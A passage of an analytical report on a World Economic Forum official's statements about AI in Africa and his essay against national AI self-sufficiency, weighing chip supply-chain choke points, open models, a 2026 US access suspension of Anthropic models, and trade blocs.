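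#### Smaller commitments

The Gates Foundation agreed to put $7.5 million over three years into a Rwandan centre for expanding the use of AI in health, farming and education, African Business reported in *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*. This was the firmest funding commitment announced in Kigali, but it was one eight-thousandth of the fund's target and came from a foundation that already worked with C4IR Rwanda.

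Shortly before the summit, Cassava Technologies announced that it would install Nvidia's AI computing equipment in South Africa by June 2025, and later in four other African countries. Strive Masiyiwa, who co-chaired the summit, owns Cassava, according to Semafor's *Africa's AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda*. The project directly addresses Jurgens's second priority, but it was a private investment that did not depend on the declaration or the fund.

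### Did the summit oversell AI?

Chinasa Okolo, a researcher on AI governance who attended the summit, welcomed it as a milestone for African views on AI. But she argued that it presented AI as a cure for problems with causes such as corruption, conflict and poor infrastructure. She called this "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems.

Okolo's clearest evidence comes from a session that the African Leadership University sponsored together with Google and Sand Technologies. People there received a report with the claim that AI is the "only way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. She pointed out that technology companies gain from such claims, because African governments are probably the largest potential market for AI on the continent. She also objected to plans for a large language model in every African language, and argued that smaller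 models that run on phones would often be more useful.

The declaration is more careful. Its signatories acknowledged risks as well as opportunities, and promised to teach citizens about both. Speakers also discussed the obstacles. Kagame raised connectivity, and according to The New Times' *How Africa can fix barriers, ensure AI is a transformative tool*, a panel on the second day warned that AI would remain a privilege of the few unless infrastructure and costs improved. Bilal Mateen of the health organisation PATH told African Business that no single event could solve every problem, but that such meetings kept up momentum. Okolo's charge therefore fits some of the sponsors better than it fits the governments that signed.

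Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, told African Business that Africa should deal with basic infrastructure before making grand plans for AI. UNDP's *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* estimates that one mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, on a continent where about 600 million people lack a reliable supply. The signatories did not say how they would choose between spending on AI and spending on basic infrastructure.

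Okolo accepts that the two aims can overlap. Countries that want to take part in AI research need electricity, telecommunications and education, and these would remain useful even if enthusiasm for AI faded. Jurgens's priorities could be partly defended in the same way. Training people has wide benefits, but he asked for energy to power data centres, and households would gain only if governments built enough capacity for both. Jurgens does not appear to have publicly answered Okolo or addressed this choice.

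## Jurgens's case against national self-sufficiency in AI, and other statements

In Kigali, Jurgens called for more investment in Africa's AI capacity. A year later, in his most developed argument about AI, he warned governments against trying to own every part of the technology. His statements from 2024 to early 2026 already include a short version of this argument.

### Work, trade and cybersecurity

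In June 2024, Jurgens told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that AI mostly complements human skills and can help workers move up the skills ladder (*WEF's Jurgens*, 2024). He was speaking in Dalian at Summer Davos, the Forum's annual meeting in China. CGTN's short summary doesn't include his evidence or specify which jobs he meant. Cathy Li's remarks at Davos in January 2026 suggest that whether AI helps workers depends partly on employers. She criticised executives who planned to cut entry-level jobs because of AI, as Davies reported in *AI sovereignty requires partnerships, not isolation, says World Economic Forum’s AI chief*.

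The theme of Davos 2025 was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age". In a press release quoted in the Institute for Supply Management's *Davos* (2025), Jurgens said leaders "must balance innovation with responsibility". He later wrote in *How collaboration and technology are shaping the future economy* (Jurgens, 2025) that countries should invest where they have a competitive advantage "rather than try to replicate the unachievable". He also wrote that making technologies widely available would make them easier to govern. The alliance's Presidio AI Framework suggests the opposite for open models, which are harder to control.

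In January 2026, *AI is Supercharging a Global Cyber Fraud Crisis* (Jurgens, 2026) described a British engineering company that lost $25 million to criminals who used AI-made voices on a video call. Jurgens argued that AI could automate such crimes but could also prevent them by detecting fraud and checking identities. He blamed weak defences on regulation that differs between countries, too little sharing of intelligence, and a lack of skills in smaller companies. The same month, he and Paolo Dal Cin of Accenture signed the preface to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which lists an "enduring sovereignty dilemma" among the causes of weak security.

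Jurgens was also responsible for emerging technologies, according to his World Economic Forum profile. The Forum covers these in its yearly Top 10 Emerging Technologies reports. The 2025 list included generative watermarking, which puts hidden marks in AI-made content so that software can recognise it later. The Forum publishes the list as an institution, so it is weak evidence of Jurgens's own view of any entry.

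### The argument of "The myth of AI sovereignty"

Jurgens's essay first appeared in Foreign Policy, and the Forum republished it in April 2026 as *The myth of AI sovereignty*. AI sovereignty is a country's control over the chips, data centres, data and models its AI depends on. Jurgens argues that full control was always an illusion, and that it would be "the inferior option" even if a country could achieve it.

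Jurgens starts from the supply chain, which he describes as a series of choke points, or steps that only one or a few suppliers can perform.

| Step | Main suppliers, according to Jurgens |
|---|---|
| Very pure silicon for chips | A few producers, with important plants in the United States, Germany and Japan |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch circuits onto silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker, at about $380 million each |
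| Optics and lasers for those machines | Zeiss and Trumpf |
| Making the chips | TSMC and Samsung |
| Graphics processors, the main AI chips | Nvidia |
| Networking and custom chips | Broadcom |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung |

These companies improve together. When ASML builds a better machine, designers can plan new chips. TSMC's advances in making those chips allow new kinds of AI system. These need faster memory, which Samsung then develops. A country that copies one step therefore has to catch up with companies that keep advancing. A new European chip factory "begins at zero", Jurgens writes, and the leading companies will have moved further ahead by the time it reaches today's frontier.

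Jurgens uses China as his test case because it has more money, a larger home market and longer-term plans than almost any other country. It has pursued technological self-sufficiency since 2006 and, by his figure, has spent $150 billion, partly on replicating Dutch lithography, but its companies are still several generations behind. He concludes that if China cannot succeed, self-sufficiency is a "strategic dead end" for middle powers.

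His alternative is for each country to become indispensable at one point in the chain. The Netherlands has more influence over AI than many countries with far larger industrial programmes, because every maker of the most advanced chips needs ASML. Jurgens calls this "effective veto power". He exaggerates when he says that the Dutch neither design nor make chips. NXP, based in Eindhoven, does both, though it does not make the advanced processors that train AI models. A more serious problem is that ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, for parts that Jurgens calls irreplaceable, so Germany holds part of that veto power.

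Several of his other examples do not fit the advice. Vietnam has become a preferred place for foreign companies to manufacture, but they could move elsewhere. Gulf states offer cheap energy for data centres, as do other regions. Japan's Rapidus, a new government-backed maker of advanced chips, is trying to catch up with established manufacturers, which Jurgens tells Europe not to attempt. He argues that Rapidus will compete on speed and customised production instead of volume. That may make Rapidus a useful supplier, but customers could still go to TSMC.

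It is also unclear how many governments want the self-sufficiency Jurgens argues against. Researchers at Stanford University distinguish "harder" sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" kind, in which a government keeps some control over what it buys from abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) gives examples of policies that fall well short of the harder kind. Chile and Taiwan are paying for open models that suit their cultures, and France and Brazil are strengthening their regulators. Jurgens writes that governments will spend over $1 trillion by 2030 "chasing a sovereign stack", but does not say which projects he counts. If the total includes policies like these, it overstates government spending on self-sufficiency.

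### The Arizona factories

Jurgens opens the essay with the Arizona factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He says the United States is spending nearly $12 billion to replicate Taiwanese production there, but that the factories will still make chips a generation behind Taiwan's once they are all running. "Even when you can move the factories, you cannot move the learning curves," he writes.

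The $12 billion appears to combine $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans that the US government agreed to give TSMC in 2024. TSMC has to repay the loans, and it is paying for most of the project itself. The sum is small for this industry. At Jurgens's price of $380 million each, it would buy 31 of ASML's machines and leave too little to build a factory. He describes the project as "three years in", although TSMC began construction in 2021. His claim about the chips is plausible, because TSMC introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first.

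The example is good evidence that spending cannot quickly bring a country level with the leader, but that is a narrower conclusion than the one Jurgens draws. A government that fears a war or blockade around Taiwan wants a backup supply, and chips one generation old would be far better than none. Jurgens accepts that the factories reduce dependence on Taiwan. They are not an attempt at self-sufficiency either, since a foreign company owns and runs them. The United States persuaded the best supplier to build on its soil, which is closer to the partnerships Jurgens recommends.

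His case is strong on chipmaking. The Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* also treats the idea that Europe could make its own advanced chips as an illusion. But it identifies energy as the main constraint on AI now, and describes energy sovereignty as a matter of how fast a country can modernise its grid. Governments can do much of that work at home, even if it is slow and expensive.

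### Models are easier to copy than chips

The argument is weaker for AI models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Chinese lithography, by contrast, is several generations behind ASML's. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it on their own computers.

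Models are easier to copy because a company can buy or rent the chips to train one, learn from published research, and train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that US politicians and companies, including Anthropic, have accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation, and that Beijing calls the charge groundless. If the accusation is true, Chinese developers are less independent than their results suggest. It would still count against Jurgens's argument, because a follower could then copy a leader's work before it goes out of date.

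Few countries could match China's spending on models, but they do not need to, because a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer or the developer's government later objects. The ministry still needs chips, and it has no guarantee that the next version will be free to download. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) builds on this possibility, proposing that middle powers such as France, Nigeria and India develop and share open AI systems that each can adapt. It defines sovereignty as resilience rather than ownership. The Stanford HAI researchers also recommend open-source development to reduce dependence.

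A country can also protect itself by making sure it can replace any one supplier, an option Jurgens does not discuss in the essay. This is compatible with his broader view, since he wrote in 2025 that open markets and supply chains would reduce reliance on proprietary systems. But it weakens his framing of the choice as one between independence and indispensability.

### What happens when a supplier cuts off access

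Two months after the Forum republished the essay, governments saw how quickly they could lose access to an American model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

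Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, used the episode to argue for the kind of control that Jurgens had called an illusion. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, compared dependence on a few AI providers to dependence on a single source of energy. A change in one company's policy, or a political dispute, could cut off vital systems at once. He proposed three tests of whether a country really controls an AI system:

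- It can adapt the model to its own needs and decide when to update it.
- Its data stays in the country, and no outside company can reach the systems that hold it.
- It can move the system to other computers and keep it running if a supplier shuts down a service.

Gomez has a commercial interest in these tests, because Cohere sells models that governments and companies can run themselves, but the tests are still useful. For example, a data centre on national soil fails the third test if its software stops working when a foreign company withdraws it. None of the tests requires a country to make its own chips, and Gomez wants countries to choose among several providers. He and Jurgens therefore disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest.

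The June order is also weaker evidence than Gomez implied. It lasted less than three weeks. The US Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. American customers lost access too, so the order did not harm only countries that depend on imports.

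Even so, the episode reveals a gap in Jurgens's essay, which praises ASML's veto as a source of Dutch power but says little about the countries subject to such a veto. In June those countries included close US allies, and none of them could stop the order. The G7 Research Group observed that the order strengthened an existing wish for technological sovereignty among the other G7 members, who met at Evian days later. A Korea Times column, *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, described the new question for governments as "not which model is best, but which can be accessed at all". Jurgens does not appear to have commented publicly on the order.

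### The Forum's answer: invest selectively

The Forum had already published a more practical version of Jurgens's position in January. *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), produced by the AI Global Alliance and the consultancy Bain & Company, recommends "strategic interdependence", meaning that a country invests at home where it has an advantage and relies on trusted partners for the rest. Li, not Jurgens, signed the foreword with a Bain partner. Li also made the paper's case to Davies at Davos.

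The paper's main evidence is that the United States and China accounted for about 65 per cent of investment in AI between 2010 and 2024, from electricity and chips to applications. Few countries could afford to match them at every stage. By contrast, Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which would sell many of the chips, urged every country at the same Davos meeting to build AI infrastructure, Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026) reported.

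The Forum and Bain also have a partial answer to Gomez. They advise governments to ensure they can move work between clouds and types of hardware, so that no single supplier can lock them in, and to keep the option of running more of it domestically later. Their model is Singapore, which runs critical government and research work on national infrastructure and buys extra capacity from global companies. A country that had done this would have coped better in June than one whose services all ran on a single American model.

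This protection costs money, since European cloud services can cost up to 40 per cent more than the alternatives, according to a Capgemini executive cited in eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions*. The premium may be worth paying for a hospital system or a tax office, but probably not for most office software. The paper's weak point is the word "trusted", because most G7 governments would have called the United States a trusted partner on 11 June.

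### Countries with no choke point to offer

Jurgens tells countries to find a narrow field in which they can become essential, but by definition only a few can. ASML took decades to reach its position, and the essay gives no method for a country without a comparable company, scarce material or large market. It does not mention any African country.

The Forum–Bain paper is more helpful here. It sorts economies into five groups, from "global AI value chain leaders" to "emerging collaborators", which have little AI capacity of their own. An emerging collaborator without plentiful energy, land or capital should first improve its internet connections and train people, then use open or partners' models for local needs such as farming and health, paying for computing as it uses it. One with plenty of all three could build data centres and sell capacity to its neighbours. Either course could make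 the country better off, though not indispensable.

India is the paper's example of a country that began with adoption. It built digital identity, payment and health records systems first, and 86 per cent of its firms are now exploring or using AI, though it has only about 3 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. The example is encouraging but hard to copy, since few poor countries have India's population or software industry. India also still depends on foreign suppliers, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) argues that countries like it need assured access to AI while managing the risks of that dependence.

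Jurgens's call in Kigali for African computing infrastructure is consistent with the essay in one respect. In the essay he objects to countries trying to own the whole supply chain, and an African country that filled a data centre with imported Nvidia chips would not be doing that. He even praises the Gulf states for building data centres. But his reasons in Kigali differ from those in the essay. The four priorities he lists in Kigali are things every country needs for AI-driven growth, so they cannot give any one country a special position. Data in African languages is the priority closest to the essay's advice, because Jurgens argues in the essay that global models often overlook regional data.

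The two positions are most consistent if African governments share the infrastructure. The Forum and Bain recommend regional facilities for countries that cannot afford their own, and the signatories in Kigali promised regional data centres. Jurgens has not publicly explained how his two arguments relate.

### Trade in blocs

The essay's argument depends on trade, since a country that specialises needs suppliers that will keep selling it everything else. Governments are increasingly organising that trade in blocs. The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains with its allies and partners. Its signatories include Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. In July 2026, 29 countries, among them Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. George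 Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that the new organization could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica.

Jurgens's argument can still hold in a world of blocs. Specialisation can work well inside a group of allies, and Pax Silica is based on the assumption that no member will make everything. Washington and Beijing also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit in May. But a bloc changes what a country gains by specialising. The country can sell its specialty only to permitted partners, and it may have to choose a side to get the chips it needs. Countries with nothing essential to offer have the least say in those terms. China is courting them with 5,000 places for AI training over five years and access for 30 countries to an AI weather-warning tool.

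Jurgens's advice could make trade less reliable. A choke point gives a country power because its government can threaten to cut off something everyone needs. If more countries acquired one, more governments could make that threat, and importing countries would have more reason to pay for the domestic alternatives that Jurgens considers a waste of money.
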